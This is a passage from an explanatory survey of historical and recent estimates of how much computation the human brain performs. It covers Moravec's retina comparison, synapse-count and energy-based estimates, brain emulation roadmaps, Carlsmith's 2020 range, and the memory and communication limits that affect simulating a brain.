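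An advantage of this method over counting switches or synapses is that it doesn't require knowing how the retina's cells compute. In the same exchanges, another commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that microtubules, protein filaments inside each cell, take part in the brain's computing, and that Moravec would have to raise his figure at least a hundredfold if they did. Moravec answered that his comparison started with the whole retina, not with individual neurons. A program that delivers the same edges and motion as the retina accounts for everything that happens inside the retina's cells, whatever the mechanism. The answer is weaker for the rest of the brain, because it assumes that hidden mechanisms contribute no more there than in the retina. Carlsmith notes that some possible mechanisms, such as certain kinds of computing in a neuron's input branches, may not be present in the retina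 in the same way.

Simulating the retina cell by cell would take far more computation than Moravec's method. In a 1985 article in the magazine *BYTE*, quoted in an online discussion of Moravec's paper, John Stevens calculated that simulating 10 milliseconds of one retinal nerve cell's activity would require solving about 500 simultaneous nonlinear equations 100 times. This would take a Cray supercomputer several minutes for one cell and at least 100 years for 10 million cells or more. At 100 years, the simulation would run about 300 billion times slower than the retina, whereas Moravec thought that a Cray 2 could produce the retina's results at full speed. Stevens and Moravec may have had different Cray models in mind, but that explains very little of the gap, which exists because Stevens wanted to reproduce the cells themselves and Moravec wanted to reproduce only their output.

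Moravec also used chess to check his retina calculation (Moravec 1998, *Power and Presence*). Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his 10^8 MIPS estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took this as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. A brain estimate of 10^13 operations per second would imply an efficiency of about 30%, which is no easier to rule out. A one-teraflop brain would have had a third of Deep Blue's computing power, which is also conceivable because a human player examines far fewer moves than the machine did.

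### What else the retina does

Moravec's comparison assumes that the retina does little more than detect edges and motion. If it does much more, a program that only detects edges and motion doesn't match it, and the 10^9 figure is too low.

Neuroscientists have catalogued several other retinal functions. Carlsmith describes experiments in which the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, although the delay in its light-sensitive cells would suggest that it lags behind. When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells signal the missing flash. The retina also adapts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, although the firing of its neurons can cover only about two. It can suppress vision while the eye jumps between points and the image sweeps across the retina.

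The variety of cells also suggests that the retina has a longer list of functions, since a circuit that only detected edges and motion would hardly need so many types. Moravec's five kinds are broad classes. Helga Kolb's review *How the Retina Works* (American Scientist, 2003) divides the horizontal cells into one to four types, the bipolar cells into 11, the amacrine cells into 22 to 30 and the ganglion cells into about 20, depending on the species. That makes 54 to 65 types, not counting the light-sensitive cells.

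Some of this was known long before *Mind Children*. *Retinal Processing of Visual Images* (Michael, 1969) reported that the retinas of frogs and ground squirrels combine information to a degree that rivals the cortex of primates. This comparison is also a reason for caution, since it implies that species differ in how much processing happens in the retina. A function found in the retina of a frog or salamander may be absent from a human eye, because the human cortex can do the work later.

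The 10^9 estimate is incomplete because it leaves out some of the retina's functions, and it is unclear how much computation they would add. One specialist told Carlsmith, for instance, that he did not expect adapting to light to add much. A better estimate would come from a program that reproduces everything the ganglion cells send down the optic nerve.

### Network models of retinal cells

Researchers can test such programs against real retinal cells. They show pictures or films to a piece of retina, record when its ganglion cells fire, and fit a model that predicts the firing. Artificial neural networks seem to predict firing better than some older kinds of model. Such a network consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Carlsmith calculated how much computation two of these networks require.

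Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled primate ganglion cells with a two-layer network, which captured about 80% of the variation in firing that a model could in principle explain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the recorded responses at more than 0.7. The retina's own reliability was 0.8, so little was left to explain in those recordings.

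Both models need far more computation than Moravec estimated. His figure for the retina is equivalent to 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell. Carlsmith estimates that the primate model uses about 10^5 FLOP every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s per cell. The salamander model uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but most of that computation is in its first layer, which many cells can share. If one network predicted 2,500 cells, the total would rise only to 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell.

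For a retina with a million ganglion cells, the salamander model gives 10^13 FLOP/s and the primate model 10^14. These are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith scales them to the whole brain using the ratios for neurons, volume, energy and synapses, and gets 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s from the salamander model and 10^17 to 10^20 from the primate model.

Much of the difference from Moravec's estimate comes from the task. The primate model predicts a cell's firing 1,200 times per second, while Moravec's program processes each patch ten times per second, which accounts for a factor of 120. The remaining factor of about 1,000 comes from the computation behind each output, 10^5 FLOP for the primate model and 100 instructions for Moravec's program. Whether the finer timing is necessary depends on whether the rest of the brain uses it. A robot that only has to avoid obstacles may not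 need to time the appearance of an edge to the millisecond.

The totals also depend on how many cells share a network. If Carlsmith had given every ganglion cell its own copy of the salamander model, his estimate for the retina would have been 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^13. He assumed one network per cell for the primate model because he was unsure how much more compute it would need to cover more cells. If cells can share that network too, the 10^14 estimate is too high.

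Carlsmith treats the results as only weak evidence for a high brain figure. The researchers chose network sizes that predicted well, and nobody had shown that smaller networks would fail. He also points to networks that recognise objects in photographs. One of them, EfficientNet-B2, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten colour images of 224 × 224 pixels per second. The salamander model needs more than twice as much for a black-and-white input of 50 × 50 pixels.

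EfficientNet-B2 also provides a rough estimate. It uses about 200,000 FLOP/s per pixel, so a million-pixel image would take 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s at the same rate. This is 200 times Moravec's figure for the retina but only a fiftieth of the estimate from the salamander model. The network also identifies objects, so a good deal of its computation is for work that the cortex does, not the retina. However, it doesn't anticipate motion or adapt to changing light as the retina does. Scaling 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s up to the whole brain gives about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s by neuron count and 2 × 10^16 by Moravec's volume ratio.

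The network models could also be too small. They cover a narrow range of images and leave out adaptation to light. They may miss correlations between the firing of different cells, which the brain might use. Results from salamanders may not carry over to people.

An artificial retina would be the most direct test. If a computer sent signals down the optic nerve and the patient saw normally, the computer's speed would be an upper limit on the speed needed to do the retina's work. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no implant came close to restoring normal sight. According to Markus Meister, a neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, the obstacle was connecting a device to the individual fibres of the optic nerve, not computation.

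## Counting synapses, spikes and energy

To scale up from the retina, Moravec needed a program that did the retina's job. Nobody had such a program for most of the brain, so other writers counted its parts instead. They multiplied three numbers:

synapses × events per second at each synapse × operations per event.

An event is usually the arrival of a spike. The synapse then releases a chemical messenger, which slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the receiving neuron's membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, that neuron fires a spike. Counting arrivals includes the thousands of inputs that determine whether a neuron fires. Moravec had left these out when he counted neurons as switches.

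### The inputs behind each figure

Merkle made the simplest version of the calculation in 1989. He multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second, counted each impulse as one operation, and got 10^16 operations per second. Kurzweil's 1999 figure is close to this but uses different inputs. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, which gives 2 × 10^16. In a later book he derived the rate of 200 from a reset time of five milliseconds. The reset time limits how fast a connection can work, so his figure is for a brain in which every connection works at its maximum rate.

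In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from 100 billion neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. Counting each bit as an operation, he multiplied these to get 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which he rounded to 10^17. He regarded this as an upper bound. The true value might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a machine would not need to copy that redundancy.

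The highest figure comes from a mailing-list post about uploading, the copying of a person's brain into a computer. Leitl (1997), in *UPLOAD*, started from the same 10^15 synapses as Merkle but planned to update each one every millisecond, at 100 computer operations per update, for a total of 10^20 operations per second.

In the 1998 commentary by Hanson and others, Anders Sandberg divided the 30 billion neurons of the cortex into columns of about 100, with each column representing a single state. He put the number of columns at about 10^8 and assumed that each one connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions per second. His inputs actually give 3 × 10^8 columns, and because the calculation squares this number, rounding it to 10^8 made the result nine times lower. Grouping the neurons also didn't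 reduce the number of connections below a low estimate of the individual synapses in the whole brain, which is also 10^14.

The table compares these estimates with that of Robert Freitas, whose inputs Carlsmith quotes. The last column repeats each calculation with 0.1 to 1 event per second, the average rate that Carlsmith uses.

| Estimate | Synapses or links | Events per second at each | Operations per event | Operations per second | At 0.1 to 1 event per second |
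|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 | 10^14 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10^14 | 100 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Leitl, 1997 | 10^15 | 1,000 | 100 | 10^20 | 10^16 to 10^17 |

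Leitl's figure is 10,000 times Merkle's because Leitl assumes an update rate 100 times higher and 100 times as many operations per update. Kurzweil and Merkle nearly agree only because Kurzweil's synapse count is a tenth of Merkle's, which offsets most of his twentyfold higher rate.

The firing rate is the input that most needs correcting. Recordings from living brains mostly show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times per second, and these rates may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of neurons in the cat's visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second across the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

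The correction lowers Leitl's figure only if the machine can skip inactive synapses. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second even when no simulated neuron is firing. Skipping the inactive synapses would cut the work by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Existing neural network software often does unnecessary calculations on zeros in the same way, but Carlsmith considers this an engineering problem, not a feature of what the brain does.

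He argues that each arriving spike needs only one operation because a spike is all or nothing. When one arrives, the program adds that synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Estimates of how finely a synapse's strength or a neuron's voltage can vary run from one bit to about seven, so he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, compared with 32 bits for a standard floating-point operation.

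Freitas divided his 10^14 bits per second by the 64-bit word length of large supercomputers and concluded that the brain runs at "about one teraflop". The quotient is 1.6 teraflops, the same as Nagle's, although Freitas started from synapses and Nagle from Moravec's book. The division is no more convincing here, because a processor can store 64 one-bit events in a single word but still has to add up 64 different synaptic strengths. With one addition per event, Freitas's inputs require a hundred teraflops.

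### The energy budget

Counting synapses can't verify the firing rate, so Merkle tried to use the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on the total. The brain consumes about 25 watts, which he reduced to 10 because much of the energy does no useful computing. He then divided by the energy needed to move a nerve impulse one step.

The step he chose was the jump between two nodes of Ranvier. Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap, or node, about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. The membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and each passing impulse discharges it. For a small node with a surface of 30 square microns, the capacitance is 3 × 10^-13 farads. The insulated stretch beside it adds twice as much, for a total of 9 × 10^-13. The voltage is 0.11 volts, so the energy per jump is

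½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.

Ten watts pay for at most 2 × 10^15 such jumps per second.

Merkle converted jumps into synaptic operations by estimating the distance between synapses. He reasoned that a person can recognise an image in 100 milliseconds. In that time, a signal can travel about 100 millimetres and cross at most 100 synapses, at a millisecond each. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so the limit is also 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second.

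This last step doesn't work because it counts only the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, while each fibre also branches and reaches thousands of synapses in parallel. Merkle's node is 2 microns long, which implies a fibre about 5 microns thick. A brain made entirely of such fibre would hold about 80,000 kilometres of it. At one synapse per millimetre, that is about 80 billion synapses, or less than one per neuron. Synapses must be far closer together than Merkle assumed, and the energy for one jump may be enough for many synaptic events, but fibres without insulation use more energy per millimetre. His figure is a reasonable limit on how far impulses can travel, but not on how many synapses they reach.

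A later calculation estimated the limit that energy places on the firing rate. According to Carlsmith, Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for each neuron to average only 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. By this estimate, the cortex could not sustain the 10 impulses per second in Merkle's synapse count, or the 100 and 200 that Bostrom, Sandberg and Kurzweil assumed.

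Physics also limits the brain's computation, regardless of how neurons work. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. In 2016 Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half that minimum, and concluded that the brain performs no more than 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. With the correct value, the limit is about 7 × 10^21. The brain is probably far below this limit, since Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and nerve cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy per bit. If the whole brain is that inefficient, it handles only about 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^16 bits per second.

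### Copying the mechanism or the result

All these counts assume that a computer has to reproduce what each synapse does. Moravec rejected the whole approach when Sandberg offered his column estimate. His reply, also in the commentary by Hanson and others, was that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." How much useful work a switching event does depends on the structure around it. The brain's components are slow, and a fast serial processor can use methods that the brain cannot. The objection also applies to Moravec's own 1976 estimate, which counted switching events.

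The same dispute came up on the Extropians mailing list in April 2000, about a single cell. Paul Hughes cited a 1992 simulation of a Purkinje cell, a large neuron of the cerebellum. Although the model was simplified, an Intel i860 processor took almost 60 minutes to simulate one firing. An i860 could perform at most about 80 million FLOP/s, so one firing took up to 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If every neuron needed that much computation per firing and fired 0.1 to 1 time per second, simulating the brain in real time would need up to 2 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

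Brown (2000), in *Neuron Computational Requirements?*, replied that by this reasoning his old 8088, a personal-computer chip from 1979, would also require vast processing power to duplicate, because the movement of electrons in its circuits is so hard to simulate. The important question for AI is how much useful computation the complexity produces, and he thought Moravec's comparison with the retina had shown that the answer was "not very much".

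Brown is right that the computing power needed to simulate a thing's physics is a poor measure of how much computing the thing does. But a programmer can ignore the electrons in an 8088 processor because its designers ensured that only the ones and zeros affect the result. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) call this scale separation. Where it exists, a model can leave out the small, fast processes and still get the large ones right. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies change the large flow. Nobody has shown whether the brain has scale separation or, if it does, at what scale.

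Even where a simple description exists, neuroscientists may have trouble finding it. In 2017, Jonas and Kording tested this by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a microprocessor from the same era as Brown's chip. They could observe and manipulate any part of the 6502. Carlsmith reports that the methods found interesting structure in the data but didn't meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. Someone with only those methods might well have had to simulate the transistors.

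Bostrom saw that this affects which estimate of the brain's computing power is relevant. He expected that a program could eventually replace whole modules of 1,000 neurons with code that needs much less computation, down to Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. But if researchers learn how to simplify the modules only by first building a whole brain out of individual neurons, the simplified version will come after human-level AI. The first human-level machine would then need closer to 10^17 operations per second than to 10^14.

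### How complicated a neuron is

The strongest argument for simple models is that a neuron can affect behaviour only through the signals it sends to other cells. Carlsmith therefore argues that a model can leave out everything else that happens inside the cell, as long as it sends the right signals at the right times. The argument holds whatever the cell's chemistry, but it doesn't establish how much computation a program needs to produce those signals.

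The computation needed to simulate the brain's neurons depends heavily on the model used. In 2004 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich compared how many FLOP several models need to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity. His own simple spiking model needed 13, while the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how electric currents through the membrane produce a spike, needed 1,200. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s with the simple model and 10^17 with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Both treat the neuron as a single point. Detailed models divide its branches into many compartments and solve the equations in each, so 10,000 compartments per neuron would bring the total to 10^21 FLOP/s.

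An entry in Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix with almost the same inputs comes to only 1.2 × 10^18. It counts Izhikevich's 1,200 operations per second instead of per millisecond, which makes the total a thousand times too low.

The branches do seem to matter. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict when a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron would fire. To match it to the millisecond, they needed networks with five to eight layers. When they removed the model's NMDA receptors, which stay open for a long time after a signal arrives, a single hidden layer was enough, so much of the complexity came from those receptors. However, the networks were trained to match a simulated neuron, and predicting every spike may require more accuracy than the brain's tasks do.

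It would be better to compare such models with real neurons, but the experiments aren't possible yet. Researchers can't record or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they don't know what patterns of input it normally receives, let alone how it responds to all of them. Whether a set of inputs makes a neuron fire can also depend on exactly when they arrive. Bostrom thought that time steps of one millisecond would capture this for nearly all purposes, but would increase his estimate tenfold. In 2005, Kurzweil allowed much more computation, with 1,000 calculations for every spike at every synapse to cover interactions in the branches, and arrived at 10^19 calculations per second.

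*Neuron Computational Requirements?* (Hanson, 2000) proposed measuring the level of detail neuroscientists actually used instead of arguing about which level was right. Hanson wanted an inventory of neuron types, of which Sandberg guessed there were about 1,000, and the computing power required by the best simulation of each. Comparing two simulations of the same type from different years would show how fast modellers were learning to simplify. This would measure the progress that Moravec and Brown assumed, provided that the later simulation still did everything the neuron does.

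### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg took up the question again with Bostrom. In May 2007, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute invited neuroscientists, computer scientists and others to a workshop on brain emulation. In the roadmap that followed a year later, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed at a series of levels of detail. For each level, they multiplied the number of things to simulate by the operations each required per time step and the number of time steps per second.

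| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | Spikes of single neurons, state of each synapse | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each compartment | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 |
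| Protein complexes | Also the states of assembled proteins | 10^27 |
| Distribution of complexes | Also their positions in the cell | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

Even the coarsest level of detail with an estimate needs a thousand teraflops, ten times what Moravec allowed. It groups the brain's neurons into 10^8 populations of about 1,000 each, the same size as the groups in his figure.

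The estimates for the two levels below it don't quite follow from their inputs. For the spiking network, 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per connection and 1,000 steps per second give 10^19 FLOP/s, not the published 10^18, as Carlsmith also noticed. For electrophysiology, 10^15 compartments at the stated 1,000 FLOP per millisecond each give 10^21 FLOP/s. The published 10^22 would require 1,000 FLOP at each of 10,000 time steps per second. Both discrepancies are tenfold, much smaller than the gaps between levels.

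An informal poll at the workshop put the required detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants thought a coarser model would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to include protein complexes. Carlsmith warns that these participants in an emulation workshop were probably not typical of the field.

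They were also answering a harder question than Moravec's. An emulation has to reproduce a particular person's memories and skills, and some participants expected that capturing individual differences would require modelling the electrical behaviour inside cells. A machine that only has to be as capable as some human doesn't need to reproduce those differences. An emulated brain also needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the muscles would take about a hundred teraflops and simulating a world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred, and they treated both as minor additions to the computing required.

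Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part, later said that the report was not really a roadmap. In a 2014 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he objected that it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not explain how to work out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. Without that, he argued, nobody can say which level of detail is necessary. On this view, the roadmap's figures are estimates of the hardware needed at each level of detail, and the workshop's preference among those levels was only a guess.

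### Large simulations

Teams that build brain simulations have also estimated how much computation a full-size one would need. In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM estimated that simulating the human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Dharmendra Modha, a co-author of the paper, gave a journalist a figure of 4 × 10^16 operations per second that same year. Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, gave 10^18 in 2012 for a very detailed simulation, and about 4 × 10^29 in 2018 for one down to the molecules.

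Blue Brain, which began in 2005, aimed to simulate a rodent's brain. Its first goal was to simulate a column of 10,000 detailed neurons in real time on a 22.8-teraflop computer. That is 2.3 billion FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s for a human brain with 86 billion neurons. In a postscript to his paper, Bostrom gave 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which fits a brain of only 10 billion neurons.

In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and a group of Japanese researchers announced a much larger simulation of similar detail, covering the whole cortex of a mouse. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. One second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. Fugaku can perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the simulation used all of that, running it in real time would take about 1.4 teraflops per neuron, which is more than the lowest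 estimate for the entire human brain. At that rate, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 10^23 FLOP/s. The real requirement is lower, because simulations rarely use a supercomputer's full speed.

The worm *C. elegans* shows that computing speed isn't the only obstacle to simulating a brain. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Simulating its whole nervous system with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and 10,000 compartments per neuron would take about 4 teraflops, well within reach of an ordinary graphics processor. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to build one, told him that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. Schons notes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that sceptics of the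 field commonly cite the lack of such a simulation.

The wiring diagram records which neurons connect, but not how strongly or how each cell responds. A shortage of people may also be part of the problem. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. A simulation of the worm can have the right number of neurons and still not do what the animal does, so it is hard to treat the computation a simulation needs as the computation needed for a nervous system's abilities.

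### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith's 2020 report is the most thorough attempt to weigh all this evidence. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the method of counting synapses and neurons, which he calls mechanistic. He starts with one FLOP per spike at each synapse, then adds allowances for computing when neurons fire and for learning. He finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would cover all of this, and that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, would add little. Some estimates are higher for identifiable reasons. For example, Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for the 20 milliseconds over which the effect of each spike builds up and fades, and arrived at a minimum of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought that a model could summarise this process with little computation or leave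 it out.

Moravec applied the second method, which Carlsmith calls functional, to the retina. Carlsmith also reports three estimates by Kurzweil that scale up from other parts of the brain to the whole. One used a program for locating sounds and gave 10^14 calculations per second. Another used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10^8 calculations per second, and gave 10^15. The third, from 2012, started from the computation needed to imitate what Kurzweil calls a pattern recogniser in the neocortex, and gave 10^14. Carlsmith gives these methods less weight because it is unclear what else the brain region does and how far the rest of the brain resembles it. But he takes comparisons with the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

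The third method uses the energy limit from Landauer's principle. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the required computing power exceeds this limit, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The fourth method uses how fast the brain moves information, and he mentions it mainly to encourage others to pursue it.

He judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's cognitive tasks, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21. These are personal degrees of confidence. His training is in philosophy, not neuroscience, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him were more inclined than others to low figures. Several of them also seemed to start from different defaults, which strongly affect the answer because there is so little evidence. Some assumed that a simple model was adequate until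 shown otherwise, while others assumed that the biological detail mattered until shown otherwise.

One teraflop is a tenth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but he has not shown that it is too little. He compares his task to studying an old steel bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough to build another. Even if the answer is 100,000, a clever builder might manage with fewer. He also thinks the case for a figure below his range is stronger than the case for one above it. A program that needed only one teraflop would have to do the work of the brain's synapses with one operation for every ten or more spikes that reach them.

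## Memory and communication

Carlsmith's figures assume that a computer has enough memory and can move data to its processors fast enough. A high FLOP/s figure guarantees neither, so two computers with the same FLOP/s can finish very different amounts of work. A processor must fetch two numbers from memory before it can add them, and the fetching often takes much longer than the addition. The processor therefore sits idle more in a program that uses each number only once than in one that uses each number many times.

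Supercomputer operators measure the difference with two tests. Linpack solves a dense system of equations and reuses its data heavily. HPCG, short for High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, solves a system in which most coefficients are zero, so the machine spends far more of its time fetching data. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, lists the Italian machine HPC7 at 571.5 petaflops on Linpack in June 2026 (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops) and Japan's Fugaku at 442. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) puts Fugaku ahead, at 16 petaflops to HPC7's 5.95. China's LineShine, which leads both lists, ran HPCG at only 1% of its Linpack speed.

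A program that adds up the inputs to simulated neurons is more like HPCG, because it fetches the strength of each synapse and uses it for a single addition.

### How much memory a brain needs

In his 1998 chapter, Moravec observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, or one megabyte per MIPS. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations per second, and the largest supercomputers of 1998 could have a trillion bytes and do a trillion calculations per second. Dividing memory by speed gives the time a computer takes to run through its memory once, which at this ratio is one second.

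Moravec thought customers kept the ratio of speed to memory steady by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory. The first Macintosh, at half a MIPS with an eighth of a megabyte, seemed very fast but could run only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes and was intolerably slow. He allowed for exceptions, such as video processors, which need many MIPS per megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras, which need few.

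The brain seemed to fit the rule too. Most of its memory is probably in the synapses, and Moravec guessed that each one can hold about a byte. With 10^14 synapses, the brain would have 100 million megabytes, which matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. In the 1998 commentary, Sandberg agreed that experience with models supported one byte per synapse. But the match depends on Moravec's choice of inputs. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, it needs ten times as much memory, and if it does only 10^12 operations per second, it has 100 to 1,000 bytes for each operation per second.

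The machine that Nagle wanted to build in 1990 would have had too little memory to store one byte per synapse, even if its speed of 1.6 teraflops had been enough. One byte per synapse requires 10^14 bytes, about 3,000 times the machine's 32 gigabytes. At his price for memory, 10^14 bytes would have cost $12.5 billion, compared with $32 million for the whole machine.

Bostrom argued in 1998 that the bottleneck would be processing speed rather than memory. He assumed that each synapse passes on 100 signals per second and stores about one byte. Computers have about one byte of memory for each operation per second, so a machine fast enough to process the signals would have far more memory than it needed. On his figures, it would do 10^17 operations per second and have 10^17 bytes, 200 times as much as 5 × 10^14 synapses require. He recognized that memory would become the bottleneck if the machine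 needed only a thousandth of that speed, as Moravec's approach implied, but he expected that a program that replaced whole groups of neurons would need less memory as well.

The argument fails at realistic firing rates. With one operation per signal and one byte per synapse, speed is the bottleneck only if the average synapse receives more than one signal per second. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, the simulation needs one to ten bytes of memory for each operation per second, so memory is at least as limiting as speed.

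Computers have also moved away from Moravec's ratio. The Graph500 supercomputer ranking lists Fugaku with about 4.9 million gigabytes of memory, or about a hundredth of a byte for each FLOP/s it achieves on Linpack. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the brain's tasks. A computer with that speed and Fugaku's ratio of memory to speed would have about 10^13 bytes, a tenth to a hundredth of what 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need at one byte each. Designers can add memory, but it is expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory at 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

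One byte per synapse may also be too little. Leitl allowed 50 bits in 1997, because a simulation has to store each connection's strength, its delay and the address of the neuron at the other end. An address among 10^11 neurons takes 37 of those bits. Leitl rounded up to 10^17 bits for the brain, or about 1.25 × 10^16 bytes, more than twice Fugaku's memory. He calculated that this would take 100 million of the densest memory chips then in laboratories, which would weigh 50 tons and draw 100 megawatts. A program could save most of the address bits if the brain's wiring is as regular as Moravec believed.

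### Getting the data to the processor

Leitl then optimistically estimated that a 1997 personal computer could read all this from memory at 10^8 words per second. At that rate, matching his estimate of 10^20 operations per second for the brain would take a trillion such computers, or 32,000 years on one computer for each second of brain activity.

This calculation assumes that every operation needs a new word from memory. Leitl allowed 100 operations for each synapse update, and most of these could use data the processor had already fetched. If each update needs only one new word, the requirement drops to 10^18 words per second, or ten billion computers. If the program also skips synapses that receive no spike, it drops to between one and ten million computers. That is still an enormous number for 1997, and it depends on the speed of memory rather than the speed of arithmetic.

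Many processors, each with its own memory, can together read data much faster than a single processor. Bostrom thought that brain simulations should be fairly easy to divide up in this way, perhaps even among volunteers' computers on the Internet. But the parts have to exchange results. Moravec had already met this problem with the Connection Machine, a parallel computer that Thinking Machines built from thousands of tiny processors linked in a grid.

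In 1998, Hanson questioned Moravec's claim that AI researchers had lacked powerful computers before the 1990s, asking whether some of them hadn't used Connection Machines. Moravec answered that a few AI laboratories had the CM-2 model, with 4,096 processors, but hardly used it. He had spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992 trying to run a program that combined a robot's sensor readings into a map of its surroundings.

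The program used two grids, one for the readings and one for the map, and had to realign them repeatedly. Each time, data had to travel between processors that were not neighbours. Moravec tried half a dozen arrangements, but communication delays kept him from getting more than about 40 MIPS, or about 10,000 instructions per second for each processor. His desktop workstation, a Sparc-2, delivered 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done as well for much less money and trouble.

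The CM-2 was very good at problems in which each processor mainly needs data from its neighbours, such as calculating the stresses in each small element of a solid object. How well such a machine could run a simulated brain depends on how many of the brain's connections are local. Moravec's program is only one case, though he reported that other users had the same experience. The later CM-5 had a more flexible network, but even the smallest one cost a few million dollars.

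### Traversed edges per second

In May 2015, AI Impacts proposed comparing brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* gives several reasons. As a computer grows, the number of connections it needs for fast communication grows faster than the number of processors, so communication increasingly limits large machines. The brain also seems to spend at least 10% of its energy sending signals over a distance. Spikes, which carry most long-distance signals in the brain, are easier to count than the brain's computations.

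TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. The Graph500 benchmark measures it on a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The computer generates a huge random graph, arranges it in memory, and picks 64 starting nodes at random. From each one, it visits all the neighbours, then all the neighbours' neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. The score is the number of edges divided by the time the search takes. The search involves hardly any arithmetic, but the next node may be anywhere in the machine's memory.

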